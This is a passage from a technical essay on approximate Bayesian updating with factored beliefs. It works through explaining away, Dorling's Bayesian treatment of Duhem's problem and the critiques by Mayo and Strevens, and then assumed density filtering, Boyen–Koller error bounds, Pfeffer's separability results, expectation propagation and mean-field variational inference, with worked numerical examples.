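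The running example differs slightly from a noisy-OR, but this hardly matters when E happens. With a noisy-OR, learning that A holds would return the probability of B to 0.215 instead of 0.2. The difference matters more when E doesn't happen. If the hungry resident takes the last apple, the probability of each rule falls to 0.033, and then learning that A holds raises the probability of B back to 0.2. This coupling is positive because if A holds, the resident must have broken a rule, and with these numbers breaking two is no less likely than breaking one.

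*Intercausal Independence and Heterogeneous Factorization* (Zhang and Poole, 2013) uses "independence" in a different sense. There, "intercausal independence" describes cases like the noisy-OR, where each cause contributes to the effect through its own separate mechanism. This can reduce the computation needed, but it doesn't make the causes independent after someone observes the effect.

Second-hand evidence generally produces weaker coupling. If the newcomer only heard about E from someone who is four times as likely to report it if it happened as if it didn't, the probability of each rule rises to only 0.342, and the ratio that tests for coupling is 0.35 instead of 0.11. Druzdzel and Henrion find that, with a noisy-OR, knowing for certain that the effect is absent doesn't couple the causes, but an unreliable report of its absence couples them positively.

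Unobserved causes can even reverse the sign. Druzdzel and Henrion construct an effect with three causes, A, B and X. These are the probabilities of the effect:

| | Both A and B | One only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| X present | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| X absent | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0 |
| X unknown (even odds) | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If the learner knows whether X is present, observing the effect couples A and B negatively in either case (0.594 against 0.64, or 0 against 0.04). If X is equally likely to be present or absent and the learner doesn't know which, the coupling is positive (0.297 against 0.25). So a learner can't always work out the sign of the coupling by considering each possible background separately. This reversal doesn't occur with a noisy-OR.

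### When one component entails or excludes another

The components so far were independent until an observation coupled them, but others are logically related, so even their prior isn't a product. For example, a rule against picking any fruit on a neighbour's land entails a rule against picking apples there. The combination "fruit rule but no apple rule" is therefore impossible, but a product of marginals gives it zero probability only if the fruit rule has probability 0 or the apple rule has probability 1. If the fruit rule has probability 0.2 and the apple rule 0.3, the product gives this combination a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14.

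The problem then persists even with observations whose likelihoods split. Suppose a hungry resident passes a neighbour's plum tree without picking anything, which has probability 0.9 under the fruit rule and 0.3 otherwise. This likelihood depends on only one component, the fruit rule, so it splits. But a newcomer who updates the two rules separately will raise the fruit rule from 0.2 to 0.429 and leave the apple rule at 0.3. They now think the fruit rule is more likely than the apple rule, even though the fruit rule entails the apple rule. The exact calculation starts with prior probabilities of 0.2 for both rules, 0.1 for the apple rule only, and 0.7 for neither, and it gives the fruit rule 0.429 and the apple rule 0.5.

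Hypotheses that exclude each other, such as driving on the left and driving on the right, cause a similar problem. The learner can often avoid such problems by choosing different components. The side the group drives on can be one component with two values, and the fruit and apple rules can be one component with three. Separate updating can then be exact again.

### Which hypothesis is to blame for a failed prediction?

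Two independent hypotheses can also become mutually exclusive, which happens whenever a prediction that relies on both fails. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem observed that scientists are always in this position, because a theory yields predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions about instruments, conditions and outside influences. A failed prediction shows that the theory and the assumptions can't all be true, but logic alone doesn't settle which part is false.

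When Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers rejected the assumption that there was no further planet, rather than the theory, and found Neptune. Some of them explained Mercury's deviation from its predicted orbit in the same way, but in that case the theory was wrong. Gershman (2019) uses Neptune as an example to argue that auxiliary hypotheses can lead to discoveries, although psychologists often treat protecting a favoured theory in this way as a flaw in human reasoning.

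The philosopher Jon Dorling proposed a Bayesian treatment in 1979, using a puzzle about the moon. Astronomers had observed that the moon's motion was gradually speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory predicted this, and scientists celebrated the result as a triumph. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, which meant that the observations conflicted with the theory. Scientists treated this as a minor embarrassment. Instead of the theory, they gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and other influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter.

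Dorling restates the calculation in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). Let T be the relevant part of Newton's theory, with a prior of 0.9, and H the auxiliary assumption, with a prior of 0.6. Dorling treats T and H as independent in the prior.

| Joint hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the observation | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and H | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
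| T only | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.897 |
| H only | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.100 |

The theory barely moves, from 0.9 to 0.897, while the auxiliary assumption falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

The likelihoods are rough estimates of what a scientist of the time would have believed. If H is false, some poorly understood influence is at work, and Dorling puts the chance that it produces an effect with the right sign and within 10 per cent of the right size at 1/20. If H is true and T is false, some rival theory has to explain the effect. Most serious rivals to Newton's theory explained the moon's motion no better than Newton's did, so Dorling gives only 1/50 of the rivals' total probability to theories that would predict an effect of roughly this kind. Multiplying by 1/20 for the precision of the match gives 0.001. The 1/20 appears in every surviving row, so it cancels and leaves only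 the 1/50.

Dorling shows that the auxiliary H loses more probability than the theory T mainly because T's rivals predict the observation no better, not because H was less probable to begin with. If the prior of H is 0.99 instead of 0.6, T falls to 0.75 and H falls to 0.165. If the original priors are swapped, so that T starts at 0.6 and H at 0.9, T falls only to 0.56 and H falls to 0.067. Dorling contrasts this with the failure of Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline, which most rival theories would have predicted. If the 1/50 were changed to 1, with priors of 0.9 for T and 0.99 for H, T would fall to 0.083 and H only to 0.908.

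This is explaining away with true and false swapped, because either a false theory or a false auxiliary assumption could explain the failed prediction. If scientists establish that tidal friction matters, so that H is false, the probability of T returns to exactly 0.9, just as the probability of B returned to 0.2. If they establish that H is true, T must be false.

Dorling says that T and H, though independent in the prior, will generally not be independent in the posterior. Here the posterior probability of "T and H" is zero, while the product of marginals gives it 0.003. The total correlation is only 0.007 nats, because H is almost certainly false and T can therefore provide little further information about it. But total correlation is an average, so it can be small even when the error in an unlikely case is large. A scientist who had kept only the two marginals and then learned that H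 was true would still give T a probability of 0.897, when the correct value is zero.

Whether the components are independent in the prior also depends partly on how one defines them. Dorling says that independence can hold in all the realistic examples he examined if one reads H narrowly enough.

### Does the calculation solve the problem?

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, calls this a homework problem in which a Bayesian is given a historical episode and has to find priors and likelihoods that yield the verdict scientists reached. Swapping all the numbers for T and H would yield the opposite verdict by the same method, so on Mayo's view the calculation reconstructs the scientists' judgement without showing that it was right. Mayo also objects that a prior of 0.9 for T leaves only 0.1 to share among all the alternatives, including those nobody has thought of.

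Mayo would instead ask whether H had passed a severe test, one that would probably have exposed an error in H if there had been one. If H hadn't, scientists had no grounds to blame T, but they didn't yet have grounds to declare H false either. Mayo therefore regards a posterior of 0.003 for H as far too confident.

The objection is fair about the inputs, and Dorling's robustness checks answer only part of it. They show that the priors of T and H can vary widely without changing the verdict, but the verdict does depend on the 1/50, which is a guess about the beliefs of nineteenth-century scientists. The calculation does establish that the question to investigate is how well the rivals to T can explain the result if H is true. Philosophers still disagree about the calculation's value as history. Hartmann (2024) thinks that Bayesian methods are making progress elsewhere, but doubts that Imre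 Lakatos, a philosopher known for reconstructing such episodes, would have been impressed.

Michael Strevens had a different complaint. In *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), Strevens argued that the standard solution begs the question against those who think the problem has no solution. Strevens's alternative considers only the news that T and H are not both true:

$$P(T \mid \text{not both}) = P(T)\,\frac{1 - P(H \mid T)}{1 - P(T)\,P(H \mid T)}$$

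This requires no estimate of how well rival theories predict the observation. The formula doesn't assume independence either, but if T and H are independent in the prior, P(H | T) is simply P(H), and both posteriors can be calculated from the two priors alone. The two probabilities then fall in proportion to the prior doubts, 1 − P(T) and 1 − P(H). With Dorling's priors the doubts are 0.1 and 0.4, so H falls four times as far as T. T falls from 0.9 to 0.783, and H from 0.6 to 0.130.

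These are very different from Dorling's posteriors of 0.897 and 0.003, and Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman (2005) raise an objection about the difference. Scientists learn a particular observation E, which is more specific than the fact that T and H are not both true. Strevens's formula gives the right posterior for T only if the extra detail in E does not further change the probability of T. Fitelson and Waterman argue that this idealisation is far stronger than it appears and oversimplifies the problem.

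In the table for the moon, the formula is right about T only if E is as likely when T is true and H is false as it is, on average, when T is false. It is right about both T and H only if E is equally likely in all three surviving rows, which amounts to replacing Dorling's 1/50 with 1. In Dorling's case, E has probability 0.05 in the second row and averages about 0.021 when T is false, so neither condition holds.

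Strevens replied in the same year that the objection misread the proposal. The formula was meant to isolate the part of E's effect that comes from refuting the conjunction, and E can affect T in other ways as well. Dorling's figures divide neatly along these lines:

| | Prior | After learning "not both" | After learning all of E |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.9 | 0.783 | 0.897 |
| H | 0.6 | 0.130 | 0.003 |

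The refutation lowers the probability of T by 0.117, and the rest of the evidence restores nearly all of that loss, because T combined with a false H explains the moon's motion better than the rivals do on average. Strevens can therefore consistently say that his formula measures the first step. But a scientist who wants to know how probable T is needs both steps, and the second requires the kind of estimate that Strevens's formula leaves out. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, which compares the two treatments, also favors Dorling's.

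Neither treatment keeps T and H independent. After the refutation alone, their total correlation is 0.24 nats, and the product of the marginals, 0.783 × 0.130, gives the refuted conjunction a probability of 0.102. If a scientist stored only the two marginals and then heard the same news again, they would rule out the conjunction a second time, lowering the probability of T to 0.758 and that of H to 0.032. An exact learner would change nothing, because it would have already ruled out the conjunction.

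## Updating jointly, then keeping only the marginals

The scientist who hears the same refutation twice applies Bayes' rule correctly both times. The error enters in between, when the scientist keeps only the marginals of T and H. A learner who uses projection does this deliberately after every observation, in four steps:

1. Start with a factored belief q, whose factors are q₁, q₂, …, qₙ.
2. Apply Bayes' rule to the joint hypotheses, with q as the prior. The result, p̂, usually isn't a product.
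3. Compute the marginal of each component under p̂.
4. Discard p̂ and use the product of these marginals as the prior for the next observation.

Minka (2013, originally from 2001) notes in *Expectation Propagation for Approximate Bayesian Inference* that researchers in statistics, artificial intelligence and control engineering proposed this kind of method independently. Control engineers call it *assumed density filtering*. The learner picks a convenient family of distributions in advance, then replaces the updated belief with the closest member of that family after each observation. The family might be bell curves for a continuous quantity, and it can be the factored beliefs for a hypothesis with many parts. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (2023) describes using this method to track players' skills. The learner can calculate exactly how skills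 drift between matches but has to approximate after each result.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to a separate update for each component. To get the marginal of component i, the learner adds up p̂ over the values of all the other components, written h₋ᵢ:

$$\hat p_i(h_i) \;\propto\; \sum_{h_{-i}} P(E \mid h) \prod_j q_j(h_j) \;=\; q_i(h_i) \sum_{h_{-i}} P(E \mid h) \prod_{j \neq i} q_j(h_j)$$

The last sum is the likelihood of E averaged over the learner's current beliefs about the other components. So each component gets an ordinary Bayesian update, with this average as its likelihood.

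In the running example, E has probability 0.9 if A holds. If A doesn't hold, B still has probability 0.2, so E has probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The new probability of A is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.8 × 0.26), or 0.464, which is the exact marginal. If the prior really is a product, the first projection always gives the right marginals, and errors in them can appear only from the second observation onwards.

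The learner has to compute all the averages before changing any of the marginals. A learner who updated A to 0.464 and then used that value in the average for B would give B a probability of only 0.323.

Averaging over the other components can take a lot of computation, because they have up to 2^(n−1) combinations. If E depends on only a few components, the sum only has to cover those. Some likelihoods also allow shortcuts. For example, when E depends only on whether at least one of many rules holds, the learner needs only the probability that none of the other rules holds, which is a single product under a factored belief.

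Without such help, projection saves storage but not necessarily computation. *Exploiting locality in high-dimensional Factorial Hidden Markov models* (Rimella and Whiteley, 2019) studies systems whose parts evolve independently and become coupled only through observations. Computing the exact marginals after an observation generally takes time exponential in the number of parts, even when the prior is factored. The paper therefore computes each part's marginal approximately, ignoring the pieces of the likelihood that are only remotely connected to that part. *The Factored Frontier Algorithm for Approximate Inference in DBNs* (Murphy and Weiss, 2013, originally from 2001) also avoids the joint update, but by multiplying in one variable at a time and immediately summing out the variables it depends on.

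### Why keep the marginals?

The product of marginals is the closest product to p̂ in the forward direction. To prove the identity behind this, which appeared earlier without proof, multiply and divide by the product of marginals inside the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, q) = \sum_h \hat p(h) \log \frac{\hat p(h)}{\prod_i \hat p_i(h_i)} + \sum_h \hat p(h) \log \prod_i \frac{\hat p_i(h_i)}{q_i(h_i)}$$

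Here q is any candidate for the new factored belief. The first term is the total correlation of p̂ and doesn't involve q. In the second term, the logarithm of the product is a sum of logarithms, each of which depends on one component. Summing p̂ over the other components leaves

$$\sum_i \sum_{h_i} \hat p_i(h_i) \log \frac{\hat p_i(h_i)}{q_i(h_i)} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(\hat p_i \,\|\, q_i)$$

This sum is zero only when every qᵢ equals p̂ᵢ, so the product of marginals is the unique minimum.

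This guarantee covers only one step. The stored product is the closest product to p̂, but after the first projection, p̂ comes from updating an approximate prior. A learner can therefore choose the closest product at every step and still drift away from the true posterior.

### Errors that fade

Boyen and Koller (2013, originally 1998) asked in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* whether such errors accumulate when the learner tracks something that changes, such as traffic. Between observations, the system changes state at random with known probabilities. The learner updates its belief using these probabilities, conditions on the next observation, and then projects.

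Random change makes the system's earlier state matter less, and with it the learner's earlier mistakes. Boyen and Koller measure this by the *mixing rate*:

$$\gamma = \min_{s_1, s_2} \sum_{s'} \min\big[P(s' \mid s_1),\, P(s' \mid s_2)\big]$$

For any two starting states, the sum is the overlap between their distributions over the next state. The mixing rate γ is the smallest overlap for any pair. If a rule has a 0.05 chance each year of switching on when it is off, and the same chance of switching off when it is on, then γ is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1.

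Their contraction theorem states that if φ and ψ are two beliefs about the current state, and φ′ and ψ′ are the resulting beliefs about the next one, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\varphi' \,\|\, \psi') \leq (1 - \gamma)\, \mathrm{KL}(\varphi \,\|\, \psi)$$

The proof splits the transition into two phases. In the first, the system moves with probability γ to a special state that carries no information about where it started, and otherwise stays where it is. This multiplies the divergence by exactly 1 − γ. The second phase completes the transition and can't increase the divergence, because no random transition can increase a KL divergence.

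Conditioning on an observation doesn't increase the divergence either, on average over the possible observations. This is why Boyen and Koller use KL divergence. Euclidean distance also shrinks under many transitions, but an observation can magnify it by an arbitrarily large factor.

Suppose each projection adds at most ε to the divergence between the true belief and the learner's. Last step's error has since shrunk by a factor of 1 − γ, the error before that by (1 − γ)², and so on. The expected total is therefore at most

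$$\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon + \dots = \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

With ε = 0.01 nats and γ = 0.1, the expected error never exceeds 0.1 nats, however long the learner continues. An unlikely run of observations can still produce a large error, which then fades at the same rate. According to *Exploiting Causality for Selective Belief Filtering in Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2014), the analysis applies to any tracking method that uses a factored belief.

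The mixing rate of a large system can be tiny even when every part mixes well. For N independent yes/no variables that each flip with probability δ, Boyen and Koller show that the mixing rate of the whole is at most (4δ)^(N/2). With ten variables and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.0003, although each variable alone has a rate of 0.1. The worst case is the pair of starting states "all on" and "all off", which rarely lead to the same next state.

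Factored beliefs avoid this problem. If the parts evolve independently and the learner's belief is factored along the same lines, the error contracts at the rate of the slowest part. The true belief doesn't have to be factored. If each part depends on at most r parts and influences at most q, and every part has a mixing rate of at least γ, the guaranteed rate for the whole is

$$\gamma^* = \left(\frac{\gamma}{r}\right)^q$$

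When a part influences many others, information about its old state is lost more slowly than when it depends on many others. The information disappears only if every part it influences loses it, which becomes exponentially less likely as q grows.

Boyen and Koller tested the method on a ten-variable model of freeway traffic, in which the variables form two loosely connected clusters of five. They tried three ways of dividing the variables into groups. Each time, they stored a joint distribution for each group and treated the groups as independent.

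| Grouping | Guaranteed rate γ* | Average error (nats) | Speed relative to exact updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5+5, following the system's structure | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0006 | 15 times |
| 3+2+4+1, splitting those groups further | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.015 | 20 times |
| 3+3+4, ignoring the structure | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 | 20 times |

A poor grouping had over 200 times the error of a good one and was only slightly faster. On a model of a water purification plant, with eight variables in three groups, projection was 31 times as fast as exact updating and had an average error of 0.006.

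The theorem can't explain this accuracy. A rate of 4 × 10⁻⁸ guarantees only that an old error halves every 17 million steps, and the freeway run that Boyen and Koller describe in detail lasted only 1,000 steps. For the bound to imply an average error of 0.0006, each projection could add at most 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ nats. The two finer groupings also violate one of the theorem's conditions, because some variables in different groups influence each other within a single step. The theory correctly predicts that the third grouping is the worst, but the evidence that projection works well here comes from the tests.

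Part of the gap comes from the observations. The theorem assumes only that they don't increase the error on average, but in the tests they usually made it much lower, though more erratic. They helped more when the grouping was good.

The other quantity in the bound, ε, measures the error from a projection. *Exploiting the Architecture of Dynamic Systems* (Boyen and Koller, 1999) relates this error to how strongly the groups interact. The error is a sum of mutual informations, each of which measures how much information one group gives about another. If two groups are independent before a transition, the mutual information between them afterwards is at most 3 ln K × (1 − m), where K is the number of joint states of the two groups. Here m is the smallest overlap between one group's next-state distributions when only the other group's starting state differs, so it is 1 if neither group affects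 the other. For two yes/no variables with m = 0.99, the bound is 0.042 nats.

In this version of the method, the learner projects before conditioning on the observation, so the bound covers the coupling that transitions create but not the coupling that an observation such as E creates.

### When the marginals stay right

Boyen and Koller's bounds concern the whole joint distribution. In the 2001 paper *Sufficiency, Separability and Temporal Probabilistic Models*, Pfeffer (2013) asked instead when the marginals would be right, even if the joint distribution is far from a product.

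Suppose each of two neighbouring villages may have the rule about taking shoes off indoors. Every year, the first village keeps its practice with probability 0.7 and copies the second village's with probability 0.3. If the newcomer gives the rule a probability of 0.8 in the first village and 0.4 in the second, its probability in the first village next year is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. This result doesn't depend on how strongly the newcomer's beliefs about the two villages are correlated.

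Now suppose that the first village adopts the rule whenever either village had it the year before, and that both marginals are 0.5. The marginals no longer determine the probability that the first village will have the rule next year, which is 0.5 if the villages always agree, 0.75 if they are independent, and 1 if they always differ.

The first arrangement is *separable*. A variable Z that depends on X and Y is separable if, for some weight w,

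$$P(Z \mid X, Y) = w\,P_X(Z \mid X) + (1 - w)\,P_Y(Z \mid Y)$$

Pfeffer proves that the marginals of X and Y determine the marginal of Z exactly when Z is separable, meaning that Z behaves as if a hidden switch determined whether X or Y influences it each time.

One direction follows from averaging the formula over any joint belief about X and Y, since each term involves only one of them. For the other direction, consider two beliefs with the same marginals. One gives probability 1/4 to each combination of x or x′ with y or y′, and the other gives 1/2 to (x, y) and 1/2 to (x′, y′). If the marginals are enough, both beliefs must lead to the same probability for any value z. This requires

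$$P(z \mid x, y) + P(z \mid x', y') = P(z \mid x, y') + P(z \mid x', y)$$

Changing Y from y to y′ therefore changes the probability of z by the same amount whatever X is, so the influences add. The noisy-OR doesn't meet this condition, because a second cause contributes less when the first has already produced the effect.

If every group of variables is separable in terms of the groups at the previous step, a learner can predict all the marginals arbitrarily far ahead without storing a joint distribution. In Pfeffer's example, each location's weather comes from one of its neighbours, depending on the wind. The weather at different locations becomes strongly dependent, but the predictions for each location remain exact.

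Exact prediction doesn't extend to tracking a system from observations. When the newcomer learns that the second village has the shoe rule, what they should conclude about the first village depends on the coupling.

Pfeffer (2012), in *Approximate Separability for Weak Interaction in Dynamic Systems*, a paper from 2006, investigated how much this matters and relaxed the definition. A variable is α-separable if its probabilities are a mixture that gives weight α to a separable part and 1 − α to a part of any form. When X, Y and Z are yes/no variables, the largest possible α is

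$$\alpha = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|P(z \mid x, y) - P(z \mid x, y') - P(z \mid x', y) + P(z \mid x', y')\big|$$

Approximate separability often comes from *persistence*. If a variable keeps its value with probability at least κ regardless of the other variables, it is at least κ-separable, because the learner can describe it as staying the same with probability κ and behaving in a more complicated way otherwise. In Pfeffer's example, one variable makes another up to ten times as likely to change, but the second variable is still 0.91-separable because even then it rarely changes.

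Pfeffer ran 10,000 simulations with random probabilities, using two hidden variables and a noisy observation of one of them. Projection had very small errors for separable systems, even with observations, and small errors for systems that were only half separable. Dependence between the variables was lowest at intermediate degrees of separability, so weaker dependence doesn't explain these results.

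Another test had six variables, U, V, W, X, Y and Z. The first three influence one another, as do the last three, and the only links between the two sets are that W and X affect each other. The effect of W on the next value of X depends on the current value of X. If X is off, having W on raises the probability that X is on next by 0.4, and if X is on, it lowers that probability by 0.4. Y and Z each raise it by 0.2 regardless. The joint effect of W and X therefore adds to the effects of Y and Z, which suggests the groups UV, WX and YZ rather than the more obvious UVW and XYZ.

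| Grouping | Average error in the probability of U | Average KL divergence for U |
|---|---|---|
| UVW, XYZ | 0.038 | 0.007 |
| UV, WX, YZ | 0.018 | 0.002 |

Smaller groups thus halved the error, although they cut across the obvious division of the system.

Pfeffer then separated two sources of error. *Type A* error comes from ignoring existing dependence when predicting the next state, and *Type B* error comes from ignoring it when conditioning on the next observation. In simulations with two groups, Type A error was almost as large as the total error, while Type B error was a small fraction of it. Separable systems have no Type A error, which helps explain why projection works well for them.

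### Hypotheses that never change

The newcomer's problem is different because the group's rules stay the same. Two different sets of rules never lead to the same next state, so the mixing rate γ is zero and the error bound ε/γ is infinite. Repeated sightings of E show that the error can in fact accumulate.

| Times E was seen | True marginal of each rule | Marginal under projection | True probability of both | Probability of both under projection |
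|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.093 | 0.215 |
| 2 | 0.544 | 0.623 | 0.109 | 0.388 |
| 3 | 0.554 | 0.713 | 0.111 | 0.509 |
| 10 | 0.556 | 0.895 | 0.111 | 0.802 |
| Limit | 0.556 | 1 | 0.111 | 1 |

The newcomer becomes certain of both rules on evidence that can never show more than that at least one of them holds.

After the first sighting, projection lowers the probabilities of "A only" and "B only" by 0.122 each and raises those of "both" and "neither" by the same amount. The second sighting removes most of what "neither" gained, but "both" keeps its gain. This repeats with every further sighting, so the newcomer keeps counting evidence against "neither" that an exact learner has already used. The odds on each rule (the probability that it holds divided by the probability that it doesn't) rise by almost 8/9 with every sighting and never level off.

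Random change would keep this under control. Suppose that before each sighting the group reconsiders each rule with probability m, and that a reconsidered rule is in force with probability 0.2, as in the original prior. The mixing rate of each rule is then m. If the newcomer sees E every time, the marginals settle at these values:

| Chance of reconsidering each rule (m) | True marginal | Marginal under projection |
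|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.556 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.574 | 0.699 |
| 0.5 | 0.546 | 0.584 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.464 |

Sufficiently informative observations can also correct an old error without random change. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) proves that a belief based on only recent observations approaches, in expectation, the belief based on the whole history. The rate depends on how well observations distinguish the states. But further sightings of E can't correct the newcomer's error, since they don't distinguish "both" from "A only" or "B only".

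Projection fails badly here, even though Pfeffer found that conditioning errors were small. A rule that never changes is perfectly persistent, so it is fully separable and has no Type A error, which means that all the error in the newcomer's marginals is Type B.

Pfeffer's error analysis for a simple separable system explains the difference. Any older dependence between the two variables disappears when their next values come from the same earlier variable, and shrinks when they come from different ones. It shrinks faster the less each variable depends on its source. With random probabilities, both kinds of step occur, and little of the old dependence is left for the learner to ignore. Over 10,000 such systems, Pfeffer's bound on the error in a marginal averaged 0.00066, and the actual error averaged 0.00024.

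When the rules never change, each variable depends completely on its own earlier value, so the transition removes none of the dependence between the variables, and Pfeffer's bound becomes zero divided by zero. Pfeffer's observations also concerned only one of the two variables, so they created no new dependence, but every sighting of E does. A learner inferring fixed rules therefore shouldn't expect the small conditioning errors found in systems that change enough between observations.

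### Order, and going back over earlier evidence

An exact learner reaches the same posterior whatever order the evidence arrives in, but a learner who uses projection may not, as *Expectation Propagation* (2014) notes. Suppose the newcomer sees E once and, as in an earlier example, also sees a hungry resident walk past a neighbour's full tree, which is evidence about B alone.

| Method | Probability of A | Probability of B |
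|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.256 | 0.886 |
| Projection, full tree first | 0.256 | 0.886 |
| Projection, E first | 0.464 | 0.886 |

Updating on the full tree first loses nothing, because the belief stays factored. The newcomer then updates on E knowing that B is probably true. If E comes first, the newcomer raises the probability of A and discards the coupling between A and B, so later evidence for B can't lower the probability of A again. With a fixed set of evidence, it therefore helps to start with the observations whose likelihoods factor.

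Minka's *expectation propagation* lets the learner revise earlier projections instead. The beliefs before the observation and after the projection are both products, so the update has the same effect as a likelihood with a separate factor for each component. For yes/no components, the learner can store each factor as a multiplier on the odds. The first sighting of E multiplies the odds on each rule by 3.46, and the full tree multiplies the odds on B by 0.9/0.1, or 9.

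The learner keeps these multipliers and goes back over the observations. For each observation, it divides that observation's old multipliers out of the belief, applies the real likelihood to what remains, projects, and stores the new multipliers. It repeats this until the multipliers stop changing.

In the example where E came first, dividing out its multipliers leaves A at 0.2 and B at 0.692. Applying E again gives 0.256 and 0.886, the exact values. The multiplier for A falls from 3.46 to 1.38 because B is now a likely explanation for E.

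For repeated sightings of E, expectation propagation is more accurate than projection but isn't exact. After two sightings, it gives each rule a probability of 0.569, compared with 0.623 for projection and a true value of 0.544. After three, it gives 0.627, compared with 0.713 for projection and a true value of 0.554. The error remains because, when the newcomer revisits one sighting, the others are present only as separate multipliers for A and B, which can't represent that the rules are competing explanations. Treating all three sightings as one large observation and projecting once would give exactly 0.554.

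Minka shows that with a fully factored belief, expectation propagation is the same as *loopy belief propagation*, an older method that repeatedly passes summaries of probabilities between neighbouring variables in a network. Murphy and Weiss found that Boyen and Koller's fully factored method is equivalent to a single pass of loopy belief propagation on a modified network, which suggested that further passes might improve it. On the water plant model, two passes on the original network were enough to beat Boyen and Koller's method. On a freeway model with ten chains of variables, the estimates oscillated, and the extra passes beat Boyen and Koller's method only after Murphy and Weiss damped each change by mixing in some of the previous value.

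To gain this extra accuracy, the learner has to keep the earlier observations and return to them, though Minka reports that four or five passes are typically enough. *Fast Approximate Bayesian Contextual Cold Start Learning (FAB-COST)* (2020) notes that returning to old observations makes expectation propagation less useful when data keep arriving, whereas assumed density filtering handles each observation once. The paper also describes the theory of expectation propagation as less complete than that of other approximations.

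The repeated passes may not converge, and they can have more than one stable answer, or *fixed point*. Minka found that failure to converge usually means the chosen family is a poor match for the true posterior. In the running example, expectation propagation has at least three fixed points after ten sightings of E. One gives both rules a probability of 0.784. The other two each give one rule a probability close to 1 and the other about 0.2, as if E had shown which rule was responsible. The true marginals, 0.556 for each rule, are not a fixed point.

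## Fitting the best product to the whole posterior

Expectation propagation revisits old observations but still handles them one at a time. The mean-field approximation instead treats the posterior given all the data as a single target p and searches for the product q with the smallest KL(q‖p). Statisticians call this kind of fitting *variational inference* or *variational Bayes*.

The obvious difficulty is that KL(q‖p) contains p, and calculating p requires the evidence P(D), the unmanageable sum over joint hypotheses. But P(D) enters only as a constant. Substituting Bayes' rule for p gives

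$$\log P(D) = \mathrm{ELBO}(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log P(D \mid h)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, P)$$

where 𝔼 with subscript q is an average under q, and P on its own is the prior. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the second quantity is never above log P(D), hence its name, the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO). Its first term is higher when q favours hypotheses that explain the data, and its second term penalises q for moving away from the prior.

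The left-hand side of the first equation doesn't depend on q, so any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers KL(q‖p) by the same amount. A learner can therefore find a better q without computing P(D), but won't know how large the remaining divergence is.

### Improving one factor at a time

Suppose the prior is a product, and the learner holds every factor of q fixed except qᵢ. Let 𝔼₋ᵢ be the average over the other components under their current factors, and define

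$$q_i^*(h_i) \;\propto\; P_i(h_i)\,\exp\!\big(\mathbb{E}_{-i}[\log P(D \mid h)]\big)$$

Collecting the terms of the ELBO that involve qᵢ gives

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \sum_{h_i} q_i(h_i)\log\frac{q_i^*(h_i)}{q_i(h_i)} + \text{constant} = -\mathrm{KL}(q_i \,\|\, q_i^*) + \text{constant}$$

The best choice is therefore qᵢ = qᵢ*, which makes this divergence zero. It gives the highest ELBO possible while the other factors stay fixed, so the step can't make the approximation worse. The learner then updates the next component in the same way and keeps cycling through them until nothing changes, a procedure called *coordinate ascent*. Blei and colleagues used it to sort 10,000 images into thirty groups by colour, and it was orders of magnitude faster than a standard sampling method.

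The guarantee holds only if the learner changes one factor at a time. For projection, the learner instead has to compute every average before changing any marginal.

Both updates multiply a component's prior by a likelihood averaged over the other components, but projection averages the likelihood itself, while mean-field averages its logarithm and then exponentiates. The result of the mean-field average is a geometric mean, which is never higher than the ordinary mean and is pulled down strongly by small values.

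In the running example, if A is false and B has probability 0.2, projection gives E an average probability of 0.26. The mean-field figure is 0.9^0.2 × 0.1^0.8 = 0.155, so the first update raises the probability of A further, to 0.592 instead of 0.464. The learner then updates B using A's new probability, and so on.

| Step | A | B | ELBO (nats) | KL(q‖p) (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at the prior | 0.200 | 0.200 | −1.512 | 0.565 |
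| Update A | 0.592 | 0.200 | −1.190 | 0.243 |
| Update B | 0.592 | 0.380 | −1.115 | 0.168 |
| After many updates | 0.454 | 0.454 | −1.088 | 0.141 |

The last two columns always add up to log 0.388, or −0.947. The final value of 0.454 is slightly below the true marginal of 0.464. The product of the true marginals has a KL(q‖p) of 0.142, so after one sighting it hardly matters which product the learner uses.

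Averaging logarithms makes the computation easier. If the observations are independent given h, the log-likelihood of all the data is a sum with one term per observation, so the learner can average each term separately, over only the components that the observation depends on. The ordinary mean of a product generally can't be split this way, so projecting once from all the data can be far harder than projecting after each observation.

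### Why one explanation wins

After n sightings of E, the mean-field update for A is

$$\frac{a}{1-a} = 0.25 \times 9^{\,n(1-b)}$$

where a and b are the current probabilities of A and B. The update for B is the same with a and b swapped. The more probable B is, the less the sightings support A. The table shows where coordinate ascent ends up if the newcomer starts at the prior and updates A first.

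| Times E was seen | True marginal of each rule | Projection, each rule | Mean-field, A | Mean-field, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.454 | 0.454 |
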